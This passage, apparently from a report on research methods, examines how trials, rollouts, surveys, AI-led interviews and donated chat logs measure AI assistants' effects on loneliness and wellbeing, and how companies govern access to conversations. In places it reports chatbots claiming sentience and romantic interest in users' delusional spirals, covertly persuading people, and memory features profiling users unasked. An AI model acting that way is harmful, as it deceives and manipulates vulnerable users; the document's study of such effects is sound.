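The advice brought no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference on a combined wellbeing score was −0.02, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.04. Both groups had talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

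In every group, including the control group that had only discussed their hobbies, roughly 6% to 8% of participants showed a clinically meaningful worsening of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. Without the control group, a reader might have blamed GPT-4o's advice for well over 100 cases of decline.

Luettgau and colleagues had a second model screen every reply and replace any that might be harmful. Without this screening, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. The precaution was sensible, but it means the trial measured the effects of advice that was almost all safe and doesn't show what happens to people who follow bad advice.

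### Varying an assistant's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly an assistant tried to form a relationship with its user. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers, and found a direction v in its internal activations that corresponds to warmth, self-disclosure and claims of human experience. While the model ran, they changed its activations A to

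A + λv

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the assistant was cold and formal, and at 1 it behaved like an eager friend. Unlike a written instruction, this setting held when simulated users asked the assistant to change its manner.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five settings for four weeks. Participants had a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes with the assistant each weekday. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed their emotional lives or government policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations.

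At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Averaged over the month, people assigned to the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship. Most of these effects peaked at λ = 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 behaved roughly like λ = 0.28.

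The warmth made no detectable difference to wellbeing. For emotional health, the estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but tiny average effects. This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness. However, with about 90 people per group and no adjustment for starting scores, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It would usually miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the size Zhao and colleagues found.

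Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they liked the assistant less over time but became sadder at the end of each week. That figure alone is unremarkable, because sadness rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would have shown both trends if the two were unrelated. The randomised comparison is more informative. About one more person fitted this profile for every 23 assigned to a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

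The rise in sadness over the month may have a simpler explanation. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant altogether, so they were answering the same question about a different kind of ending.

### What a trial randomises and what it merely compares

Changes over time were also hard to interpret in a shorter trial. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a Google model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a model with no information about them, access to their earlier conversations, or a summary of their intake survey. Feelings of closeness, and ratings of the model's competence and usefulness, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. But everyone had repeated exposure, so differences between the first and fifth days could also reflect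 other changes, such as participants growing used to the questionnaires.

The table separates the comparisons in these trials that random assignment supports from those it doesn't.

| Trial | Assigned by chance | Compared without random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of topic | Minutes of use per day |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal problem or hobbies, and the model's instructions | People who did and didn't follow the advice |
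| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | One session or a month of sessions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Kind of personalisation | Earlier and later days |

The comparisons in the last column are often the most interesting. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. The same was true in the hobbies group, which suggests that people ready to make changes tend to feel better whatever they discuss.

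### A test of slow effects

The four trials in the table lasted a month or less, which may be too short to detect gradual changes in users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested for a slow effect on opinion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

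Small nudges evidently don't always add up to a large change. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Slow effects on wellbeing need not also be small. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may have been rare, whereas an assistant can be warm or flattering in every conversation. Loneliness could also deepen as people lose habits, such as Marta's calls to her sister, and views on economic policy have no obvious equivalent. The experiment is more useful as a model for future studies. A wellbeing trial could give people an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, randomly vary one feature, and measure loneliness at the start and end.

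### Rare harms need very large trials

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the expected number of cases among the trial's 981 participants in a given week would be 1.5, with a 23% chance of none. Because the participants were divided among nine groups, the trial could not show which kind of chatbot made such crises more common.

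To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, a trial needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. If one assistant doubled the rate from 0.15% to 0.3%, that comes to about 15,600 people per group. If it raised the rate by a fifth, to 0.18%, the trial would need about 287,000.

Even those numbers hold only if people in crisis volunteer as often as everyone else, and they may well not. Researchers also have good reasons to protect them. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single structured conversation with the general population partly for ethical and safety reasons. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could press a "Report Harm" button at any time to end the session and alert the researchers. Because such precautions make trials safer than ordinary use, trials are less able to reveal its worst effects.

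### Dropout and paid participation

Random assignment balances the groups that start a trial, but researchers can analyse only the people who finish. Suppose 1,000 people use assistant A, which makes 200 of them lonelier, and 1,000 use assistant B, which makes 100 of them lonelier. Three quarters of the people A made lonelier then drop out, along with half of everyone else. Among those who finish, 50 of A's 450 users (11%) are lonelier, compared with 50 of B's 500 (10%), so the measured difference between the assistants falls from 10 percentage points to about 1.

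In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 61% of those who enrolled did not reach the final analysis. Some left, and the researchers excluded others for reasons such as missing three consecutive days or sending too few messages. Someone who stopped chatting because she had made new friends would have been excluded. If 10% of the people who finished had become lonelier (an invented figure), the share among everyone who enrolled could be anywhere from 4% to 65%, depending on what happened to the rest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 90% stayed to the end, so the same 10% would give a range of 9% to 19%. They also found no difference in dropout between their randomised groups.

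The best way to limit bias when people stop using the assistant is to keep sending them questionnaires and to analyse all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to. The Flourish trial included all participants in its analysis, regardless of how much they had used the app.

Dropout is a bigger problem in long cohorts such as *Living with AI Companions*, which kept only 37% of its Character.AI users for the second survey. The researchers estimated that people who stayed were more engaged with chatbots than the study's other measurements would predict. In the cohort, heavier engagement was associated with less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing. But all three were measured in the second survey, so the study can't show whether using chatbots reduced time with people or whether people who already spent less time with others turned to chatbots.

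Payment also changes behaviour. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day when the minimum was five, so many were probably just completing the task. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, less than half of Marta's hour a night in May.

Assistants also change faster than researchers can study them. Luettgau and colleagues gave every participant the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but didn't publish until November 2025. The Character.AI cohort ran from September 2024 to May 2026, so its users could have used several versions. If everyone receives an update on the same day, researchers following a cohort can't easily separate the update's effect from that of the season or the news.

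### An opt-in cohort that keeps the text private

A developer could run a cohort that links questionnaires to classifier labels while keeping conversations away from researchers. This sketch combines methods that already exist:

1. The developer invites a random sample of adult users, with extra invitations for heavy users. Each person can agree separately to questionnaires, automated labelling of their chats and human reading. Refusing one doesn't affect the others.
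2. An outside survey organisation collects the loneliness, socialisation and dependence questionnaires at the start and every month, including from people who have stopped using the assistant. It never receives any chats.
3. A sealed program reads the chats of people who agreed to labelling. It keeps weekly totals, such as the share of conversations that mention loneliness, along with minutes of use and the model version, and then deletes its working copy of the text.
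4. The same program matches these totals to the questionnaire scores, using a random code for each participant. Neither the developer nor the survey organisation can see the matched records.
5. Researchers submit their analyses in advance, and the program releases only results for groups, with noise calculated to protect each person's whole record.
6. If someone withdraws, the program deletes her records and her code. It can't remove her from results it has already published, and the consent form should explain that.

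Marta's matched record, held only in the sealed program, would show her loneliness score and her hours of use both rising from March to May. Researchers could ask whether, across thousands of people, loneliness tends to rise before or after use does. Reviewers could check the classifiers against the chats of people who had agreed to let humans read them.

The privacy protections would prevent anyone from calling a participant who reports severe distress, because nobody could see her answers. Fang and colleagues listed mental health resources in the consent form and at the end of every survey, and researchers running a cohort could do the same automatically. They should also tell participants plainly that no one is monitoring their answers. To offer calls, they would have to let someone unlock identities, which would weaken the promise of privacy for everyone.

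A cohort alone would still leave the causes uncertain, but researchers could run trials inside it. They could invite a random half of the members to take a two-week break from the assistant. Some would decline, and some of the others would take a break anyway, so the effect of the break on those whom the invitation persuaded would be

(difference in average outcome between the halves) / (difference in the share taking a break)

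If 50% of the invited people and 10% of the rest took a break, and loneliness was 0.04 points lower in the invited half, the estimated reduction in loneliness from taking a break would be 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1 points. This assumes that the invitation itself doesn't make anyone feel better or worse. The calculation addresses the question about heavy use that the OpenAI and MIT trial left open, without assigning anyone to use an assistant more.

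### Staged product rollouts

Developers often release a new model to some users before others. If those users are chosen at random, the release is also a randomised trial, and it can be large enough to study rare harms. For example, a company with 800 million weekly users could give a new model to a random 1% and keep another random 1% on the old one. If a classifier flagged 0.15% of users, that would be about 12,000 people in each group. A 5% increase under the new model would add 600 people, about four times the standard deviation of the difference expected by chance. Nobody would need to read a conversation, and the noise added for differential privacy would be negligible.

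The rollout would avoid several weaknesses of paid trials, since people would use the assistant as they normally do. But it would measure only signs. If the new model asked people more often how they were feeling, more of them would mention being lonely even if nobody had become lonelier. People who stopped using the assistant would produce no signs at all. Questionnaires from the opt-in cohort could help. If 12,000 members were split at random between the two models, researchers could detect an average change in loneliness as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, assuming the same correlation of 0.85 between scores before and after.

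The ethical objection is that most people in a rollout never agreed to an experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses what remains of a study in which outside researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to debate with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers stopped after an ethical backlash. The forum's users had not agreed to be research subjects or to argue with machines.

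A company can reply that it already changes its products without asking users. Releasing a model to everyone at once also exposes more people to any harm and makes the harm harder to detect. These points are a good defence of measuring a release that would have happened anyway, provided the company has no reason to think either version is worse for users. They do not justify building a clingier assistant to see whether people become dependent on it, or withholding a safety fix that probably works in order to count the crises it would have prevented.

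Accepting the terms of service is poor evidence of consent to either of those experiments, because few people would expect the terms to cover them. A developer could publish a notice that it measures distress during rollouts and let people opt out. It could also decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the new model, and have an outside board review the plan. If it suspects that a feature causes harm, it should test the feature on people who know about the risk and can leave, even though far fewer people will volunteer.

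## Surveys, AI-led interviews and donated chat histories

Researchers outside a company can rarely run a staged rollout, but they can question its users without its permission. They can also reach people missing from the company's logs, such as those who stopped using the assistant or never tried one. Some users will answer a survey, some will talk to an interviewer, and a few will share copies of their chats. Participants decide what to reveal, so the results depend on their memory, honesty and willingness to take part.

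### Recall and selection error

Recall error is the gap between what people report and what actually happened. If a survey asks Marta how many hours she spent with the assistant last month, she will probably guess. Other people will guess too, some too high and some too low. Random mistakes like these make real links look weaker than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

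R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between use and loneliness is 0.3, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for remembered hours of use and 0.8 for a loneliness questionnaire. The correlation measured in the survey would then be about 0.19.

Mistakes that depend on mood are more dangerous because they can make unrelated things look linked. Someone who fills in the survey on a bad night may rate herself as lonelier and also remember more evenings alone with the assistant.

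Self-reports and chat logs can give quite different pictures of the same activity. Anthropic (2025), in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, asked 1,250 professionals about AI at work, and 65% described its main role as working with them on a task, while 35% described it as doing the task for them. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. The interviewees may have misremembered, used other assistants, or reworked Claude's output after the chat ended. The two sets of percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the first are shares of people and the second are shares of tasks.

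Selection error arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. The way researchers contact people can greatly affect the results. *Declining Youth Well-being in 167 UN Countries* describes a survey across 22 countries in which wellbeing rose with age among people who answered online but fell with age among those who answered by telephone. The two methods may have reached different people, or young people may have been less willing to admit unhappiness to a stranger on the phone.

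The wording of questions also matters. Spark and Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a research team that tested its questions with young people and found that many attached a stigma to the term "AI companion". "AI character" worked much better. A survey that asks only about "AI companions" could therefore miss teenagers who talk to one every night but wouldn't call it that.

### The Gallup study of people aged 15 to 22

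In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22. It covered 16 countries and ran from 28 May to 21 August (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

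Those who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers write that the survey cannot show why.

The margin of error on the 33% would be only about 0.7 percentage points for a simple random sample of this size, but selection error could be far larger. Gallup ran the survey online, and young people who talk to AI for company may be more inclined to fill in online surveys. If, hypothetically, they were one and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 25%.

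Even so, the survey reached people whom the largest log studies leave out. OpenAI excluded users who reported being under 18 from both its voice study and Signals, though some children are presumably still in company logs as adults. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13.

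Gallup could also ask about things that seldom appear in a chat. *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), from the Russian online newspaper Век, reports that how young people rated their lives was linked especially strongly to whether their family had enough money, whether they felt safe at home, and how well they got on with a parent or carer. Those with all three in their favour rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with none. Most digital habits had weaker links to these ratings. An unsafe home could both make a teenager lonely and lead her to use a chatbot, and a developer who saw only her chats might blame the chatbot for her loneliness.

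Asking young people what helps them is less reliable. Six in ten often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and they found it almost as helpful as others found seeing a friend. But short videos were the only online activity that Gallup linked to lower life ratings after allowing for other factors. The videos may not have caused the lower ratings, and a distraction can help for an evening without improving someone's life. Similarly, Marta might sincerely say that the assistant helps her through the night, even if it isn't improving her life.

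The survey left out anyone under 15 or over 22, and probably many of those too unwell to fill in a questionnaire. Its broadest measure of online life, "digital attachment", isn't specific to AI. Век's *Исследование* (2026) reports that 42% of people with very high digital attachment were markedly lonely, compared with 20% of those with low attachment, but someone with very high attachment may never have used a chatbot.

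### How Anthropic Interviewer works

Surveys offer no way to ask respondents what they meant. Human interviewers can ask, but they are expensive, so Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with instructions for conducting research interviews. Each study has planning, interviewing and analysis stages.

Researchers first give the software their goals and hypotheses. It drafts questions and an order for the conversation, which the researchers edit. It then interviews each participant on Claude.ai, following the plan but adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Each interview took 10 to 15 minutes in Anthropic's first test. Afterward, a researcher uses the software to draw answers and quotations from the transcripts, while a separate tool groups recurring themes and counts how many people raised each one.

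Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages. If these interviews were as long as those in the test, they came to between 13,000 and 20,000 hours of conversation, or roughly seven to ten years of full-time work for one human interviewer.

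Claude then sorted the answers and put 13.7% of people in a category called "personal transformation", meaning that they most wanted personal growth or better wellbeing from AI. Of these, 21% (about 2,300 people, or 2.9% of everyone interviewed) wanted support with mental health, and 5% (about 550 people, or 0.7% of everyone interviewed) wanted a romantic connection with AI.

When Claude asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 6.1% described emotional support. The share who had received such support is probably higher. The categories for this question add up to 100%, so each person seems to have been counted only once, and someone who mentioned both faster coding and comfort after a bereavement could have been counted under productivity.

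The individual accounts are more useful for understanding how help and harm can go together. One woman valued Claude's patience and said she had had no friends or family to confide in since her mother's death. A South Korean user talked to Claude more while a friendship was under strain and later regretted not talking to the friend: "That's how I lost that friend." A classifier for emotional cues would not have found the loss of the friendship in the user's chats unless the user had returned to describe it.

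Nearly 22% of people in the study worried about losing autonomy, a category that includes AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. Claude could record several worries for each person, so this figure doesn't have the same undercounting problem. But it counts people who worry about losing autonomy, some of whom may still make all their own decisions.

Everyone in the study had a Claude account and chose to talk to Claude about AI. People who had left because the assistant upset them had little reason to return for an interview. Participants may also have softened their criticism because the interviewer was a version of Claude. Anthropic asked about AI in general and removed the names of other products from the answers, so a harm described in an answer may involve another company's assistant.

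### What Anthropic may do with the answers

Anthropic's terms allow it to keep the December 2025 interviews for up to five years and use them for research and to improve its models. If product or research staff read the answers directly, Anthropic separates the answers from identifiers such as email addresses. Participants who had switched on Claude's memory feature may have revealed more than they realised, because Claude could draw on their earlier conversations during the interview.

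The terms for interviews since 23 March 2026 also let Anthropic combine someone's responses with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of how that person uses Claude. Anthropic may analyse the responses of repeat participants together to see how their views change. Outside researchers and journalists may receive study data, subject to the choices participants make during the session.

Combining interviews with usage data could show Anthropic things that neither could show separately, such as whether people who say they rely on Claude for comfort mostly use it late at night. But the result would depend on how Anthropic grouped people. If 30 people in a group of 100 say they are lonely and 30 use Claude every night, the group's summary wouldn't show whether they are the same 30 people. Smaller groups would answer that question better but expose people more, and the terms give no minimum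 group size.

Repeated interviews could show how a person changes over time. Marta might say in March that she uses the assistant for recipes, and in May that it is her only confidant. However, the software adapts its questions to her answers, so it might ask about loneliness in May only because of something she mentioned. Including the eight questions of the short UCLA loneliness scale in every interview would make her answers about loneliness comparable from one interview to the next.

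Interview transcripts can also identify people, as Li showed with the scientists from Anthropic's first test.

### How a user donates a chat history

Data donation means that users obtain a copy of their own chats and give some or all of it to researchers. A careful study would ask Marta to go through these steps:

1. **Export request.** She asks the company for her data, usually in her account settings, and downloads a file. Data protection law entitles many users to such a copy.
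2. **Local filtering.** She opens the file in a program that runs on her own computer. It keeps only what the study needs, such as chats since March, and removes email addresses and phone numbers.
3. **Consent.** The program shows her what remains. She deletes anything she doesn't want to share, reads who will have access and for how long, and decides whether to go ahead.
4. **Upload.** The program sends the remaining data to the researchers.

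The filter could also run a small classifier and upload only its labels, so the researchers would never receive the text. But they then couldn't check the labels or discover anything they hadn't thought to look for.

The deletions in the third step protect Marta but weaken the research somewhat. If she removes the ten conversations that embarrass her most, she may remove the ones in which she seemed most dependent on the assistant. The program could record how many messages she deleted and from which weeks, so that researchers would at least know where the gaps were.

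Other people in the chats are harder to protect. Marta's file contains the letter from Pavel's solicitor, her account of the marriage and perhaps her sister's health problems. Marta can consent for herself, but Pavel and her sister haven't agreed to share this information. Replacing "Pavel" with "[husband]" does little to hide his identity from researchers who know who Marta is.

Researchers can't realistically ask everyone a donor has mentioned for consent, and asking Pavel would reveal that Marta had been writing about him. They can set the filter to remove pasted letters and messages, since other people wrote those. They can keep the rest on a secure server, publish no quotations about third parties, and delete the text once they have labelled it. These measures reduce the intrusion but still give Pavel no say. Relying on them is easier to justify in a study of what the assistant wrote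 than in one about users' marriages.

### What donated chats have shown

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users with chat histories donated by 244 of them, which contained 4,363 sessions and 413,509 messages. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially among people who used the chatbots intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and lacked strong support from other people. The chats let the researchers check people's actual use as well as their own accounts of it. Like other one-off surveys, the study can't show whether the chatbots lowered anyone's wellbeing. It also lacks chats from the other 887 people, more than three quarters of the sample.

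Donation can also let outsiders examine how commercial chatbots respond to vulnerable users. For *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from the companion app Replika. They removed short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. They added 386 conversations from a separate four-week study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1.

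A model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain observed behaviour. From those rewards they estimated π(a | s), the probability of reply type a when the user's message is of type s.

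When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1's estimated probability of offering practical support was 25 percentage points higher than Character.AI's and 30 points higher than Replika's. Replika's probability of asking a question was 22 points higher than Character.AI's. GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the four weeks went on.

The model's labels agreed with those of two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. But the model found only about a third of the replies that challenged users, set boundaries or referred them elsewhere, so the study underestimates how often chatbots do this. Differences between platforms also partly reflect how the chats were collected. Donors chose which chats to share, while participants in the GPT-4.1 study talked to it on a weekly schedule. A few very long transcripts dominate the Replika data, where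 the average length was 564 messages and the median was 30.

Some exports include both conversations and the short notes that ChatGPT's memory feature stores about users to personalise later replies. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined 2,050 of these notes from people who had donated their data. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026), 80 people took part and 65 of them had notes. ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without an explicit request. Just over half contained psychological information, a broad category that covers desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs, and 7% contained data that European law defines as especially sensitive.

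The evidence is narrower than a viral post claimed when it described the study as proof that ChatGPT secretly profiles every user. The percentages describe notes rather than people. Users had about 32 notes each on average, and a few heavy users could have supplied many of them. ChatGPT's notes can also be wrong. After one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. This was probably correct, but a note that someone "feels isolated" could be based on equally little evidence and shape every later conversation. Still, 84% of the notes overlapped directly with the wording of users' chats. The figures exclude people without memory notes and anyone unwilling to share them.

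Donation has been most valuable for studying rare and severe harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. The researchers labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

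Unlike Clio's grouped results, these logs show how a delusion developed over time. They can't show how often that happens, because the researchers selected people who had already come to harm. Identifying which replies were dangerous would also require similarly long logs from unharmed users for comparison. The sample omits people who still believe their delusions, people who deleted their chats, and people who died, unless a relative donated their logs.

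### Depth, bias, cost and exposure

| Method | Depth | Main bias | Cost | What participants expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Fixed questions and little context, but covers life outside the chats | Memory, mood, wording and who answers | Low per person | Their answers |
| AI-led interview | Reasons and events in people's own words | Who accepts, and what they are willing to tell an AI | Low per interview once the software exists, but staff still have to check the analysis | A detailed personal account |
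| Donated chats | Exact words on both sides, sometimes over months | Who donates and what they delete | High, because of recruitment, filtering and secure storage | Potentially everything they wrote, including other people's secrets |

A study can limit how many people it asks for their most private data. Researchers could give 10,000 people a short survey, interview 500 whose answers they don't understand, and ask 100 of the interviewees for chats from particular weeks. OpenAI did something similar with a pop-up survey of ChatGPT users, matching about 400 people's answers to its own logs.

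The survey can also help correct for who donates. Suppose 30% of the people surveyed are lonely, but 45% of those who donate chats are. Researchers can give each lonely donor a weight of 30/45, or 0.67, and every other donor a weight of 70/55, or 1.27. Lonely people then count for 30% of the results, the same share as in the survey. The weights can't correct for anything the survey didn't measure, such as whether people have written things to the assistant that they would never show a researcher.

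## Who may ask questions of the data, inside and outside the company

Researchers who collect surveys and donated chats need each participant's agreement. A developer's staff already have access to users' conversations and can analyse millions of them under the company's general privacy policy. Those users depend on internal rules about who may run an analysis, who must approve it and what anyone may do with the results.

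### Who can open a conversation at Anthropic

Clio processes conversations in a restricted computing environment, and only the finished clusters leave it. Tamkin and colleagues explain that a small number of authorised staff can enter this environment and open the individual records behind a cluster, while other employees see only the clusters. A few employees can also read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing Anthropic's rules or auditing its safety systems.

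Anthropic writes in its 2026 appendix on outside research that nobody, including its own employees, sees the underlying conversations when using Clio for research. This is compatible with the 2024 policy, but it is a promise about how people will behave. An employee who used Clio to study divorce would never see the letter from Pavel's solicitor that Marta pasted in, but a colleague with the right permissions could still open it for a reason the policy allows.

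The tool's design can also rule out some questions. In 2024 Clio did not support analysis by geography, so nobody could use it to find out which cities had the loneliest users, whatever their permissions. This limit doesn't depend on each employee's judgement, although Anthropic could rebuild the tool to remove it.

Tamkin and colleagues do not describe how Anthropic approves a research question. According to the 2026 appendix, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams checked outside researchers' questions against the standards they apply to the company's own studies. These reviewers all work for Anthropic. An independent ethics board, like the one that approved the OpenAI and MIT trial, can consider whether a study is fair to its participants as well as whether it exposes their private information.

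Other companies may give more people access. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action from September 2026 in which two ChatGPT users allege that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If so, a careful approval process for research would protect users from only some of the people who could read their chats.

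### Research and enforcement

Anthropic's safety team uses a version of Clio that lets authorised staff trace results to accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, the company used Claude to pick out conversations related to American politics and Clio to group them into clusters, which Trust and Safety staff then reviewed. Some clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. For others, staff ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts that had broken the rules. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

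Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts for appearing in a cluster. At the 3% error rate from the 2024 tests, a ban on everyone in a cluster of 1,000 people would include about 30 whose conversations didn't fit the cluster's description.

Research and enforcement use different versions of Clio, but they are connected. When a research run turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the grouped results to its safety team as standard practice, and Anthropic calls this an important part of its work with outside researchers too. The grouped results contain no names, but the safety team could investigate the same activity with its own version of Clio, so an academic's question could eventually lead to someone losing an account.

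This seems reasonable for spam or fraud. It is more troubling in wellbeing research, where the people breaking the rules may be the ones who are unwell. For example, someone with an eating disorder might ask for ways to hide weight loss from her doctor. A developer should decide before such a study whether its safety team may act on the results, and tell users what it decided.

### Detecting danger without knowing who is in it

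Suppose a research run produced a cluster of 300 conversations in which people described plans to end their lives. The developer could use the cluster to improve the assistant's replies, but it couldn't contact those people unless staff could trace the conversations. If staff could trace them, the developer would have a list of suicidal users, made by searching everyone's conversations.

There is a good case for keeping the link between clusters and accounts. A death is irreversible, and the assistant may be the only one a person has told. Anthropic already traces clusters to accounts to stop people from producing spam for search engines, so it can't easily argue that privacy forbids it from finding someone who is about to die. Its scale for rating conversations puts potential self-harm at 4 out of 5, "Likely needs review". Yet the cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe end with changes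 to safety measures or closed accounts, and none involves staff contacting a user in danger.

The first argument against having people review flagged users is the number of false alarms. The hypothetical classifier described earlier flagged 11,335 of a million users, but only 1,350 of them had the sign. At five minutes per person, reviewing them all would take about 945 hours, or a week's work for 24 people. These reviewers would read the private chats of nearly 10,000 people who did not have the sign. A company with 800 million weekly users would need about 19,000 reviewers to finish in a week.

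Some of those mistakes would do harm. A police visit could frighten someone who was writing a novel, or endanger someone whose violent partner opened the door. The list would also be valuable to a thief, and a court might demand it. People who knew about the list might stop confiding in the assistant, and the company could then neither help them nor count them.

A developer can offer some help without telling its staff who needs it. The assistant already processes the conversation, so it can ask directly about suicide and give the number of a crisis line. Users could also name a friend in advance for the system to alert. Neither would help someone who closes the app and has named nobody, and an assistant that misreads a crisis won't respond properly.

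It is still better to keep research data unlinked from users' identities and to build any system for intervention separately, with its own rules and notice to users. Research needs honest conversations from people who are mostly in no danger, and it can tolerate false flags that would be unacceptable if they sent someone to a user's home. However, researchers will sometimes learn that people were in danger and have no way to reach them.

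### How Anthropic ran its 2026 pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers designed studies and Anthropic collected the data. The partners were a Stanford group that studies social uses of language technology, an Oxford group that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them for their expertise and because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot.

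The partnerships began in February 2026 and went through these steps:

1. Anthropic sent each partner a guide to Clio and signed an agreement that limited what the company could review.
2. Each partner proposed research questions and turned them into facets for Clio. Anthropic's researchers helped with the wording and assessed legal risk.
3. Anthropic ran the facets on WildChat, where the partners could compare the answers with the conversations. They then had one last chance to revise.
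4. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
5. Anthropic ran each study on a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. It left out business customers.
6. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description, and altered or removed some before sending the results.
7. The partners had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft. Anthropic checked the drafts and then published the grouped data.

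No partner saw a raw Claude conversation at any stage. Anthropic paid for the runs.

The agreements let Anthropic review the research for risks to users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential company information, and inaccuracies. Partners could otherwise publish whatever they found, even if it embarrassed the company. Accuracy is the broadest of these four grounds, because a company that disliked a finding could call it inaccurate. Anthropic reports that the corrections it asked for were to descriptions of Clio's method.

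Anthropic's staff also made the final decision on which clusters to share. The table gives the proportion of clusters they altered or removed, and the proportion of conversations in those clusters.

| Partner | Subject | Source of conversations | Clusters affected | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | Claude.ai | 3.33%, plus one whole facet | 3.85%, plus one whole facet |
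| METR | Time saved by AI coding tools | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In the Stanford study, the clusters affected by the review were more than twice the average size, so their share of all clusters understates how much of the data the review affected. Anthropic writes that it shared most clusters about misuse and withheld details only where they described how users had got around its safeguards. It gave the partners a brief reason each time.

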